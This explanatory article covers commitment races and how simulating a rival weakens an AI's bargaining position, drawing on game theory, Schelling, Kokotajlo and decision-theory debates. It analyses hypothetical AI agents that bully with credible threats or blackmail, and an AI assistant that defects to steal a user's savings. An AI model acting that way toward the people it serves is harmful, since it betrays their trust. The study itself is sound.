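# Commitment races and how simulating a rival can weaken an AI's bargaining position

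## What is a commitment race?

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself to a course of action before it learns what the other has bound itself to, although both would do better if both waited. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An "agent" is anything that makes such choices, such as a person, a company, a government or a computer program. Economists have analysed the tactic of committing first since the 1950s, mostly with wage talks and military threats in mind. AI researchers became interested more recently, partly because a program might bind itself simply by changing its own code.

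### Chicken and the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. Each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If neither swerves, they crash. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives the payoffs as ranks, from 4 for a driver's best outcome down to 1 for the worst. The first number in each cell below is the first driver's payoff.

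| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. The best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight (4 rather than 3), and the best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve (2 rather than 1). The two outcomes in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves are therefore stable, meaning that neither driver could gain by changing course alone. Each driver prefers the outcome in which they are the one who goes straight, and the table doesn't determine which outcome they will reach.

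Now suppose the first driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, in full view of the other car. The first driver can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the table. The second driver now gets 2 for swerving and 1 for driving straight, and so swerves, which leaves the first driver with 4. The first driver wins by giving up an option. The second driver can't avoid this by refusing to play, because, as *Elements of Game Theory* points out, refusing amounts to swerving.

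Simple learning programs end up in the same lopsided outcomes. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports that when two naive learners play Chicken, one learns to always go straight and the other to always swerve, and small differences in their starting parameters determine which does which. A learner that takes its opponent's learning into account can drift toward going straight whatever happens, so that the opponent has to learn to swerve. The paper compares this strategy to throwing out the steering wheel.

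### Dividing ten units

Chicken has only two moves, but most bargaining is over amounts, as in the demand game. Two players divide 10 units, and each names a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number it named and anything left over is wasted. Otherwise, both get nothing. The game goes back to the mathematician John Nash, and Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already proposed modeling negotiation as a game in which each side chooses its moves separately. *Reasonable Nash demand games* (2021) states the rule for any number of players, who get what they demand if their demands are jointly feasible and nothing otherwise.

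The best response to a demand of 5 is 5, to a demand of 6 is 4, and to a demand of 9 is 1. So the pairs 5 and 5, 6 and 4, and 9 and 1 are all stable. Suppose one player can show that it has fixed its demand at 9 and cannot change it. The other player then gets 1 unit by demanding 1 and nothing by demanding more, so it demands 1. This is a first-mover advantage, the gain an agent gets when its choice is fixed and known before the other chooses. The advantage here is 4 units compared with an even split, all of which the second player loses.

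The rules of the ultimatum game fix that order. A proposer suggests a division of the 10 units, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Game theorists solve the game backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about its own units will accept 1 rather than get 0, and a proposer who foresees this offers 1 and keeps 9. A visible commitment in the demand game thus turns it into an ultimatum game, with the committed player as proposer.

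People do not play the game that way. Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran it for small sums of real money, 4 or 10 German marks. Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, summarises the results: first-time proposers offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered an even split. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders rejected 5 of 21 offers, losing money each time. Many later experiments have found near-equal splits, according to EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, a university handbook entry. The reasoning about the 9 and the 1 therefore holds only for an agent that will take the 1.

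### Why tying one's own hands can help

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of the tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He starts from a difficulty that also arises in the demand game. Any price between the least a seller will take and the most a buyer will pay is better for both than no sale. Whatever price one side insists on, it would give way rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows this. To explain how a side could hold firm, Schelling argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

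In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows this is false, because the buyer would still come out $1,000 ahead at $19,000. The buyer makes it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off, and he would do better to walk away from any price above $16,000. The seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house, and he will accept unless he refuses out of spite.

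The bet is a commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later course of action that it cannot or will not revise. Announcing "I won't go above $16,000" does not bind the buyer. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to believe that the agent will keep it, which depends on how hard the commitment is to escape. The bet is a weak commitment if the third party is easy to reach. Schelling points out that the seller in his example could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing.

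Threats need the same support. Often the threatener would not want to carry out the threat when the time came, as with a threat to ram a car that fails to give way. Schelling observes that the threatener has no reason to carry out such an act before or after the event, but may have a good reason to bind himself to it beforehand, because he never has to act if the threat works.

The other side also has to know about the commitment, because a commitment helps an agent only by changing the other's best response. A driver who has not noticed that the other threw away the steering wheel has no new reason to swerve, and the one who threw it away has given up the ability to avoid a crash for nothing. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet side builds a machine that will answer any nuclear attack by destroying the world, but delays announcing it for a few days, and the attack comes first. A commitment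 that works leaves the other party with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, calls the "last clear chance" to prevent the damage.

If both sides can make binding commitments at will and each sees the other's at once, whoever commits first wins. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer there who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets that price unless the seller has already said the same of $19,000. He then supposes that the two bargain by letter, so that an offer binds its writer on signature but reaches the other only days later. Both may commit to incompatible prices before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. A party can then have the advantage if the other knows that messages can't reach it, since a rival's commitment cannot deter someone who will not learn of it.

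With more than two parties, the order of commitments can matter in less obvious ways. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a three-player game in which the first player to commit can threaten the second into compliance. The third player can nullify this threat if it commits before the other two, but has no influence on it if it commits last.

Only some commitments are attempts to move first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitments, which one agent can make alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several. It also separates unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. For example, some American states have pledged their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote on the condition that enough other states do the same, so no state risks much by signing early. The steering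 wheel and the fixed demand for 9 are unilateral and unconditional.

### Agents that both bully and give in

Schelling wrote about people and governments, who mostly find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo (2019) gave the worry about AI systems its current name in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Kokotajlo traces discussion of the problem back to 2009 and describes his own claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

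Kokotajlo's post is about agents he calls consequentialists. He uses the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do, to mean agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to history. Such an agent does not care whether somebody deliberately arranged the bad options it faces. A less loaded name for it is "best-responding agent", because it takes the other side's behaviour as given and picks whatever is then best for it. The responders who turned down money in the 1982 experiment were not behaving like this. Somebody who keeps promises or punishes extortion for its own sake is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense either, even if a philosopher could redescribe "having kept the promise" as one more consequence.

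*The Commitment Races problem* describes agents of this kind as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, but they also yield to credible threats, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up for them. In the demand game, such an agent has good reason to commit to demanding 9 if it expects its rival to accept 1, and to accept 1 if it learns that its rival has committed to demanding 9. When both players are like this, each wants to be the one whose commitment the other learns about, so each wants to commit before learning of any commitment by the other.

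The agents also have a reason to wait, since they could learn and think more before doing anything irrevocable. Kokotajlo claims that the pressure to be first will push them to commit sooner than would otherwise be wise, while they still know little about each other, and that two hasty demands may be incompatible. This pressure to commit early makes the situation a race rather than just a game in which the first mover has an advantage.

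A commitment comes "first" if the other agent has learned of it by the time that agent makes its own choice, even if the commitment is made later in time. While reasoning, an agent may learn of a commitment by watching the other agent or by simulating it, which means running or analysing its decision procedure. A demand fixed on Tuesday can therefore come "before" one fixed on Monday, if the agent that committed on Monday had already predicted the Tuesday demand and adjusted to it.

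### What normally holds such agents back

Schoolchildren, shopkeepers and states do not spend all their time issuing ultimatums. Kokotajlo attributes this to reputation, since even a purely self-interested child will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying later. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent faces a fixed demand for 9 today and will then play the demand game with *n* other partners, each of whom hears of today's result with probability *p*. If the agent concedes, it gets 1 now, and we assume every later partner also demands 9, so it gets 1 + *n* in total. If it refuses, it gets nothing now. Later partners who hear of the refusal ask for only 5, while the rest ask for 9 and get it, so the agent can expect *n*(1 + 4*p*) in total. Refusing is better whenever 4*pn* is greater than 1.

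That condition is easy to meet. One future partner is enough if they are certain to hear of the refusal, and six are enough if each has a one in twenty chance of hearing. A bully who can work this out expects a refusal and does not make the demand. But suppose today's game is over 1,000 units while the later ones stay at 10. Conceding is now worth 100 immediately, so refusing is better only with more than 25 future partners, even if all of them hear of it. Reputation restrains threats when dealings are many, visible and of similar size. It does much less in a single encounter where nearly everything is at stake, and *The Commitment Races problem* is about such encounters.

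Repeated dealings are not a complete safeguard. Kokotajlo cites the folk theorem, a standard result that in games repeated without a definite end, sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of stable outcomes, including lopsided ones. Reputation can also help a bully, since Schelling lists it among the most potent means of commitment. A union that negotiates with many employers can convincingly stake its reputation on never backing down, while an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot.

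### A different race from the one to build AI

The phrase "AI race" usually refers to a different competition, in which companies or states try to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do, and the fear is that haste will make them careless. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models that competition. Before the race starts, developers may promise each other to act safely throughout. They then choose in each round whether to act safely or unsafely. The promise stands only if all parties agree, and the other side or an outside institution punishes a developer who breaks it.

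In that model, commitments are a remedy for the danger of rapid development, whereas in a commitment race the danger comes from the speed of committing. Such a race need not involve technology, and two heirs dividing an estate could have one. The commitments also differ, because a safety promise that takes effect only once everyone has accepted it does not let any developer present the others with a settled fact, as the driver with no steering wheel does.

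## How can simulating a rival weaken an agent's own position?

An agent can learn of a rival's commitment by simulating the rival, and a best-responding agent gives way to any credible commitment it learns of. Skill at prediction can therefore leave an agent with less money. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an example from Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and a computer program play the demand game for 10 dollars. The program can simulate the human completely. The human does not really know how the program works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and reasons that it will foresee a demand for 9 and settle for 1. So the human writes down 9, and the program writes down 1. Soares and Fallenstein call this result "uncomfortable", because the better predictor gets the smaller share.

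### The mechanism step by step

Call the agent that simulates S, and its rival R. The human's reasoning then has five steps:

1. S simulates R and finds out what R will demand.
2. S chooses the demand that pays it most, given what it found.
3. R foresees that S will do both of these things.
4. R therefore fixes the demand that suits R best, which is 9.
5. S runs its simulation, finds the 9, and demands 1.

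R demands only 9 because S would get nothing from any response to a demand for 10, so S would have no reason to demand 0 rather than 5.

The first step assumes that S has reliable information about R's decision procedure and enough computing power to run or analyse it. It also assumes that the procedure reaches an answer. If R were simulating S in the same way, each simulation would contain the other, and they might never finish.

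The second step assumes that S treats R's demand as settled. S weakens its position by adjusting to that demand, which simulating R does not force it to do. S could learn that R will demand 9 and still demand 5, and it would then do exactly as well as an agent that had never simulated R.

Some agents that avoid this adjustment in other situations still make it here. The program in the 10-dollar game follows updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy (what to do in each situation that might arise) instead of one action at a time. Soares and Fallenstein favour choosing policies partly because it protects an agent from blackmail. In their example, a blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless a wealthy AI system pays $100 million to stop it. The blackmailer will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. If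 the system compares its options once the virus is out, it will pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million. But if its policy is to refuse, the blackmailer will predict the refusal and not release the virus.

That protection works because the blackmailer acts on a prediction of what this system will choose, so a different policy would have led to a different action. The program finds no such dependence when it simulates the human. The human has never worked out what this program would do, and would write 9 because of a rumour about powerful predictors. So the program takes the 9 as given.

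R may need very little foresight in the third step. In a discussion of Gram_Stone's forum post, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one commenter objected that the human had correctly predicted the program, so the game had two perfect predictors. Gram_Stone replied that the human knows only that the program predicts accurately, and could not anticipate a less accurate opponent well enough to exploit it. R likewise needs only one general fact about S, but that fact has to be true. If S never looks and always demands 5, an R who believes the rumour demands 9 and gets nothing.

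In the fourth step, R must really be unable or unwilling to back down. Schelling's house buyer had to arrange an enforceable bet to persuade the seller that he would not back down. R may not need such a device, because S can inspect R's decision procedure to check whether R would. Kokotajlo similarly argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that an agent cannot bluff when others observe its thoughts and act on what they find. A detailed simulation thus exposes empty threats, but it also makes a sincere threat credible without further proof from the rival.

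The last step assumes that S cares only about its share of these 10 units and doesn't need to build a reputation with later partners. Given that, demanding 1 is the best S can do.

R doesn't need to be clever for these steps to work. A commenter on Gram_Stone's post observed that a rock resting on the gas pedal defeats any intelligent opponent at Chicken. Another said that anyone who plays Chicken with God wins, because God will see that the other driver won't swerve. Someone else thought perfect predictors made the point more complicated than necessary, since a player who shows their move and then leaves the room gets the same result. Simulation matters because it lets R get that result without showing S anything.

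### How often can S afford to look?

Suppose S simulates R with probability *s* and demands 5 when it doesn't. R knows *s*, but not whether S will simulate it this time.

If R demands 5, it gets 5 whether or not S looks. If R demands 9, it gets 9 when S looks, but when S doesn't look, the demands add up to 14 and both get nothing. A demand for 9 therefore earns R 9*s* on average, which is more than 5 when *s* is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. Demanding 6, 7 or 8 earns 6*s*, 7*s* or 8*s*, which is always less than 9*s*, so R switches directly from 5 to 9 once *s* passes 5/9.

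| How often S looks | R's best demand | R's average payoff | S's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 9 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 9 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Always | 9 | 9 | 1 |

An S that always looks gets 1 instead of 5. An S that looks 60% of the time does even worse, because R already demands 9 and the two clash the other 40% of the time. Once R demands 9, looking more often helps S, but never enough to bring its payoff back to 5.

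The threshold is R's safe demand divided by its greedy one, so it depends on the smallest unit the players can use. If they could name amounts to the cent, R could demand 9.99, and would do so even if S looked only slightly more than half the time.

S can be vulnerable even if it predicts imperfectly. Gram_Stone analyzes a smaller game in which two players divide 3 dollars and the first chooses between demanding 1 and demanding 2. If the second player predicts correctly with probability *p*, demanding 2 earns 2*p* on average, while demanding 1 always earns 1. Demanding 2 is therefore better whenever the second player predicts correctly more than half the time. The 5/9 in the larger game follows from the same reasoning if *s* is the chance that the simulation succeeds and S falls back on 5 when it fails.

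### Rivals who will demand 9 anyway

So far S has had no reason to look, since R demands 5 as long as S rarely looks. But some rivals may demand 9 whatever S does, perhaps because they have never thought about S. Let *q* be the share of these stubborn rivals. The rest are responsive, meaning they know *s* and choose the demand that gets them the most.

If S always looks, every rival demands 9 and S gets 1. If S never looks, it gets 5 from each responsive rival and nothing from the stubborn ones, or 5(1 − *q*) on average. If S looks just under 5/9 of the time, the responsive rivals still demand 5, and S also gets 1 from each stubborn rival it looks at, for an average of about 5(1 − *q*) + 5*q*/9.

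| Share of stubborn rivals | Never looks | Looks just under 5/9 of the time | Always looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.50 | 4.56 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.78 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1 |

Always looking is the best of the three only when more than 90% of rivals are stubborn.

Two effects produce these numbers. The first is the ordinary value of information. If every rival's demand stays fixed and S switches from never looking to always looking, S gains 1 unit against each stubborn rival and nothing against the others, an average gain of *q*. This effect can't be negative here, because S is always free to ignore what it learns.

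The second effect appears when the responsive rivals find out that S has switched. They raise their demands from 5 to 9, so S loses 4 units to each of them, an average loss of 4(1 − *q*) across all rivals. This is the strategic loss from being known to look. With half the rivals stubborn, S gains 0.5 from information and loses 2 strategically, so its payoff drops from 2.50 to 1. The gain exceeds the loss only when *q* is above 0.8. Looking just under 5/9 of the time does better because S gets more than half of the informational gain and avoids the strategic loss.

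That compromise depends on R knowing how often S looks. Suppose R cannot observe this, and looking takes no resources. Then S does better by looking every time, whatever it intended, because its rival might be stubborn, in which case looking gains S 1 unit. A responsive R can work this out, so it demands 9 and leaves S with 1, even if only one rival in a hundred is stubborn. To do better, S must be able to show that it won't look, which is itself a commitment.

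Simulating a rival is less attractive when it takes more resources, and this can even help the agent that would do the simulating. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) includes a game in which both players would prefer simulation to take too many resources to be worthwhile.

### When a simulation has run too long

S can stop a simulation of R partway through. Suppose R's decision procedure takes 1,000 steps and produces its demand only at the last one. If S stops after 600 steps, it may have learned a good deal about R, but it doesn't know the demand and cannot adjust to it. S has to choose on general grounds and demands 5. If R knows this, it also asks for 5, because asking for 9 would get it nothing. R can exploit the simulation only if it runs long enough to reveal the demand, so S should stop before then.

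S may be able to guess R's demand before then. If S can identify it 40% of the time after 600 steps, and otherwise sticks to 5, the earlier calculation applies with *s* equal to 0.4. R still does better to ask for 5. After 700 steps the figure might be 60%, and R would demand 9.

R can partly control where the danger point lies. It could replace its 1,000-step procedure with one that outputs 9 at the first step. An S that stops at step 600, or even at step 2, would then see the demand. A fixed limit on the length of a simulation therefore protects S only against rivals whose demands take longer than the limit to work out. To be safe from other rivals, S would have to avoid looking at certain things, even if it could find them quickly. Deciding when to stop thinking is itself a decision problem, which decision theorists know from a puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor.

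### Earlier and later in logical time

As with the demands fixed on Monday and Tuesday, the order that matters in these games is order in logical time rather than clock time. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) describes logical time as an informal idea. An agent is later in logical time than anything its reasoning has taken into account.

In Demski's first example, a chess player thinks about moving a bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and decides against the move. The imagined game never takes place, but her decision depends on how it would have gone, so she is logically later than that game. Demski also suggests picturing a machine that proves every theorem in some order, such as by length of proof. The logical time of a fact is then the point at which the machine proves it. He asks readers not to take logical time too seriously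 and isn't interested in defining it formally.

An agent that tries to predict something is trying to be later in logical time than the thing it predicts, so two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later. Demski says this may be a mistake, since a driver in Chicken can be better off being earlier. In the 10-dollar game, the program succeeds in being later and, as a result, gets 4 dollars less than it would from an even split.

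R can be earlier than S and still foresee what S will do by relying on general facts. In another of Demski's examples, a traveller stranded in the desert asks for a lift from a driver who will help only if the traveller is going to pay on reaching town. The driver is Paul Ekman, who can tell from people's faces whether they are trustworthy. Ekman relies on his experience of other people rather than computing this traveller's decision. He uses a general connection between faces and behaviour, which lies much earlier in logical time. The human in the 10-dollar game similarly relies on the general fact that powerful predictors adjust to what they predict.

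Demski notes that such forecasts can go wrong, because any prediction made without running the computation has some chance of failing. But he also argues that a reasoner at an early stage can accurately forecast agents with much more computing power if those agents have settled into a reliable pattern of decisions. This puts a powerful S at a disadvantage, because always giving in to a demand for 9 is about as reliable a pattern as an agent could have.

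Deciding later is sometimes an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can simulate the other wins every round. A general who knows the enemy's plan has an advantage, and a buyer and a seller who are both unsure what a car is worth may each want the other to name a price first. Commenters raised all of these cases in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). In rock-paper-scissors, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so R cannot commit in advance to a demand that S would benefit from accommodating. The demand game is different because both players want to avoid a clash, and R can use S's wish to avoid it.

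### The 2009 exchange

The same discussion contains an early version of the problem. Yudkowsky's post outlined timeless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory earlier that month, asked how such agents would settle who moves first.

Dai suggested that who moves logically first depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A, then B moves first, because B can treat A's decision as depending on B's own, while A has to take B's decision as given. Yudkowsky objected that this would put the more capable agent at a disadvantage, since an opponent at Chicken could "always toss their steering wheel out the window and get away with it". He thought a rational agent should never regret having more knowledge or computing power, because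 it can always follow the strategy it would have used with less. He also thought that if both players want to move logically first, probably neither will.

The reply in the thread was that an agent may not be able to use less computing power. Its opponents might decide to use less for the same reasons, or might not believe that it is using less, since they cannot simulate it to check. An agent that lacks the computing power, and whose opponent knows this, does not have this problem.

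Dai worked out one consequence in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs he used elsewhere in the thread, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Two agents that reason alike have a motive to cooperate, because each can expect the other to make the same choice.

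In Dai's version, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing its own. An updateless second player can still cooperate, because it follows the policy that looked best before it saw the move. But if the second player has a much faster computer, it can simulate the first player exactly and calculate the move, so it is no longer uncertain about what the first player will do. Dai argued that without this uncertainty the two decisions are no longer correlated, so the second player should defect. The first player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of the 5 they might have had if both had cooperated.

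The loss here comes from the simulation, not from a greedy demand. The simulation harms both players by removing the second player's reason to cooperate. Another commenter asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection by running an exact simulation. Dai answered that in his formulation it had no choice, because the part of the agent that reasoned about mathematical facts was a black box, and the decision theory did not control how far that reasoning went. He thought the second player might do better if it did not try to be maximally correct, but he didn't know how to build that in, and added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

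Dai called the wider difficulty the problem of "stupid winners". He illustrated it with a contest in which two of three programs meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two of the programs run timeless decision theory, and the reader supplies the third. If the reader's program runs causal decision theory, it considers only what its own move will bring about, and therefore always defects. Each timeless program has an even chance of meeting its twin or this outsider. If it cooperates, it gets 5 against the twin and 0 against the outsider, for an expected 2.5. If it defects, the twin will defect as well, and it gets 1 whichever program it meets. So it cooperates, and the outsider gets 6 when they meet. A third timeless program in the outsider's place would get only 5.

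Yudkowsky was not convinced that his theory led to stupid winners. He argued that Dai had in effect turned the game into one where an agent sometimes plays against a piece of cardboard with "D" for "defect" written on it. The cardboard may come out ahead, but that does not make it smarter or more rational than the agents it beats. Yudkowsky agreed that a piece of cardboard with no author does go logically first, though it cannot adapt to anything more complicated. But a person who puts the cardboard forward because they expect the other side to cooperate has already taken the other side's response into account, so it is doubtful that the cardboard comes first.

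This distinction matches the one between stubborn and responsive rivals. If nobody wrote the "9" on the cardboard, the rival is stubborn, and S should take its 1 unit. If somebody wrote it because S gives way, the rival is responsive and would have written 5 if S were known to hold firm. If S could reliably tell the two apart, and rivals knew that it could, S would get 1 from stubborn rivals and 5 from responsive ones. With half the rivals stubborn, S would average 3, which is better than any entry in that row of the table.

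A responsive rival, however, has good reason to pass as a simple one. Dai pointed out that an agent could rewrite itself to be indistinguishable from one that had always been simple, so that opponents could not treat the two differently. A commenter answered that opponents could still infer that a simple-looking agent had probably rewritten itself in this way. The more agents tried it, the less credible simplicity would become. Yudkowsky conceded that the real gap was in his theory's treatment of logical order. Dai agreed that this was a large part of the difficulty, but guessed that filling the gap would not fully solve the problem of the stupid winner.

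## What has been proved about games in which players can simulate each other?

In a Stackelberg game, which the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees the commitment and plays a best response. The driver who throws out the steering wheel is a leader in this sense, and so is a rival who demands 9, even if the other player learns of the demand only by simulating the rival.

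### When leading pays

In Chicken, the leader gets 4 and the follower gets 2. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader that must commit to a single move, such as rock, loses because the follower can play paper. If the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, which sets a probability for each move, it can play each move a third of the time. The follower then knows the probabilities but not the move, so neither player has an edge.

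Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that in all but exceptional games, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium (a stable pair of strategies) of the game where both players choose at once. The follower has no such guarantee. The theorem assumes that the follower sees the commitment accurately and without using any resources to do so.

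### Commitments seen through noise

Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that the leader's advantage disappears if the follower observes the commitment with even slight noise. A small game shows why. Huck and Müller (1998) ran it with students for *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
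|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays left** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays right** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both players choose at once, the leader plays right, because right gives the leader 1.60 more than left whatever the follower does. The follower also plays right, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's move before choosing, the leader does better to play left, because the follower will also play left and the leader will get 4.80.

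Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move, and the report is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader plays left will assume any report of "right" is an error and play left anyway. But the leader could then earn 6.40 by switching to right, so the follower was wrong to be certain. If neither player randomises, the only remaining equilibrium is one in which the leader plays right, the follower ignores the report and the leader earns 3.20.

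In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. With 1% noise, the game above also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays left 99% of the time. The follower always answers a report of "left" with left, and answers a report of "right" with left about 49% of the time. The leader then earns about 4.78 on average, almost the full 4.80. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996), Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger proved that typical games with a little noise have an equilibrium outcome close to at least one of the noise-free outcomes. In *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (2009), Bhaskar describes one exception, in which the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

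The students behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. With 1% noise, the number of leaders playing left rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise it rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate session of ten rounds it settled at 9 of 11. Huck and Müller attribute this to followers mostly believing the report and leaders learning that they did.

Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed that in many standard games the leader's advantage vanishes if the follower has to give up even a little payoff to see the leader's move, because a follower who is already sure of the move will not do so. The advantage returns if the players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that it can also survive, in an equilibrium with randomising, when the follower can choose how much payoff to give up for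 more precise information.

A simulation is likely to be noisy and to take resources to run, so these results may give some protection to an agent that simulates its rivals, but they give less in the demand game. In that game, demands of 9 and 1 are an equilibrium even when the players choose at the same time. This equilibrium survives noise because a follower who expects a demand for 9 will demand 1 whatever the simulation shows. The even split survives for the same reason. Noise can take away the leader's power to choose between these outcomes, but both remain possible.

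### Paying to simulate

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer start with an ordinary two-player game and give one player, the simulator, the extra option of simulating the other. A simulator that uses this option learns the move the other player is about to make and plays a best response to it, but a fixed amount *c* is subtracted from its payoff. The other player chooses without knowing whether it has been simulated.

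If somebody subsidises simulation, so that *c* is negative, the simulator always runs the simulation, and the simulated player becomes a Stackelberg leader who can commit only to pure strategies. If *c* is high enough, the simulator never runs it, and the players play the original game.

The main example in between is a game about trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings and could hand it to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble gets $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank, because Bobble would gain more by defecting if she trusted it.

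Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, Bobble, and then trust it only if it is going to cooperate. The game now has an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time. At that rate, trusting Bobble blindly costs Alice an average of $7,000 in stolen savings, the same as simulating it, so she is willing to do either. She simulates it five times out of six. If Bobble defects, it gets $150,000 the one time in six that she doesn't simulate it, for an average of $25,000, the same as it gets by cooperating. On average, Alice comes out $16,250 ahead and Bobble $25,000 ahead.

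If the price of looking fell to $1,000, Alice would still look five times out of six, because Bobble's payoffs determine how often she looks. Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in general that there are finitely many threshold costs, and that between consecutive thresholds there is an equilibrium in which the simulator's strategy stays constant while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the simulation cost *c*.

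They also prove that simulation can help both players in every "generalised trust game", meaning a game in which both would do strictly better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to a definite move. Barring certain ties between payoffs, such a game has an equilibrium with simulation that both players strictly prefer, provided *c* is low enough. The players may not reach that equilibrium, though. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, simulating Bobble is not worth $7,000 to Alice, and she leaves her money in the bank as before.

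### When the option to look does harm

The same paper has a game in which the simulator loses. Its payoffs are below, with the simulator's first.

| | Other player plays X | Other player plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator plays A** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator plays B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always does better with X, so the simulator plays B and gets 2, while the other player gets 1. But if the simulator is going to simulate them, the other player can choose Y, which makes A the simulator's best response. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. Free, voluntary simulation is enough to create this second equilibrium.

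The option to look can still leave the simulator worse off when looking has a small cost. If looking costs 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the other player chooses Y 95% of the time, and the simulator looks half the time, plays A otherwise and averages 0.95. The original equilibrium, which gives the simulator 2, also survives unless somebody subsidises simulation, so the loss is not certain.

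Simulation can harm both players when one of them needs to keep a secret. In another example, two people can start a business that earns them 100 each. One of them then locks up the profits behind a four-letter password. The other could try to steal the profits by guessing the password, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to jail. If simulation takes few resources, the second person can find the password by simulating the first. The first person foresees this and refuses to start the business.

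In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. For games in general, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that it is computationally hard to work out whether simulation can make both players better off.

Their results also show when the demand game goes badly for S, the agent that simulates its rival R. If S is certain that R will demand 5, it learns nothing by looking, so the even split is an equilibrium even if looking is free. But if 10% of rivals are stubborn, looking earns S an extra 0.1 units on average. If looking costs 0.2, S has no reason to do it, responsive rivals can safely keep demanding 5, and S averages 4.5. A known cost can therefore protect S in the same way as a promise not to look. If looking costs only 0.05, S would look, responsive rivals would raise their demands to 9, and S would end up with 1.

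### Rivals who roll dice

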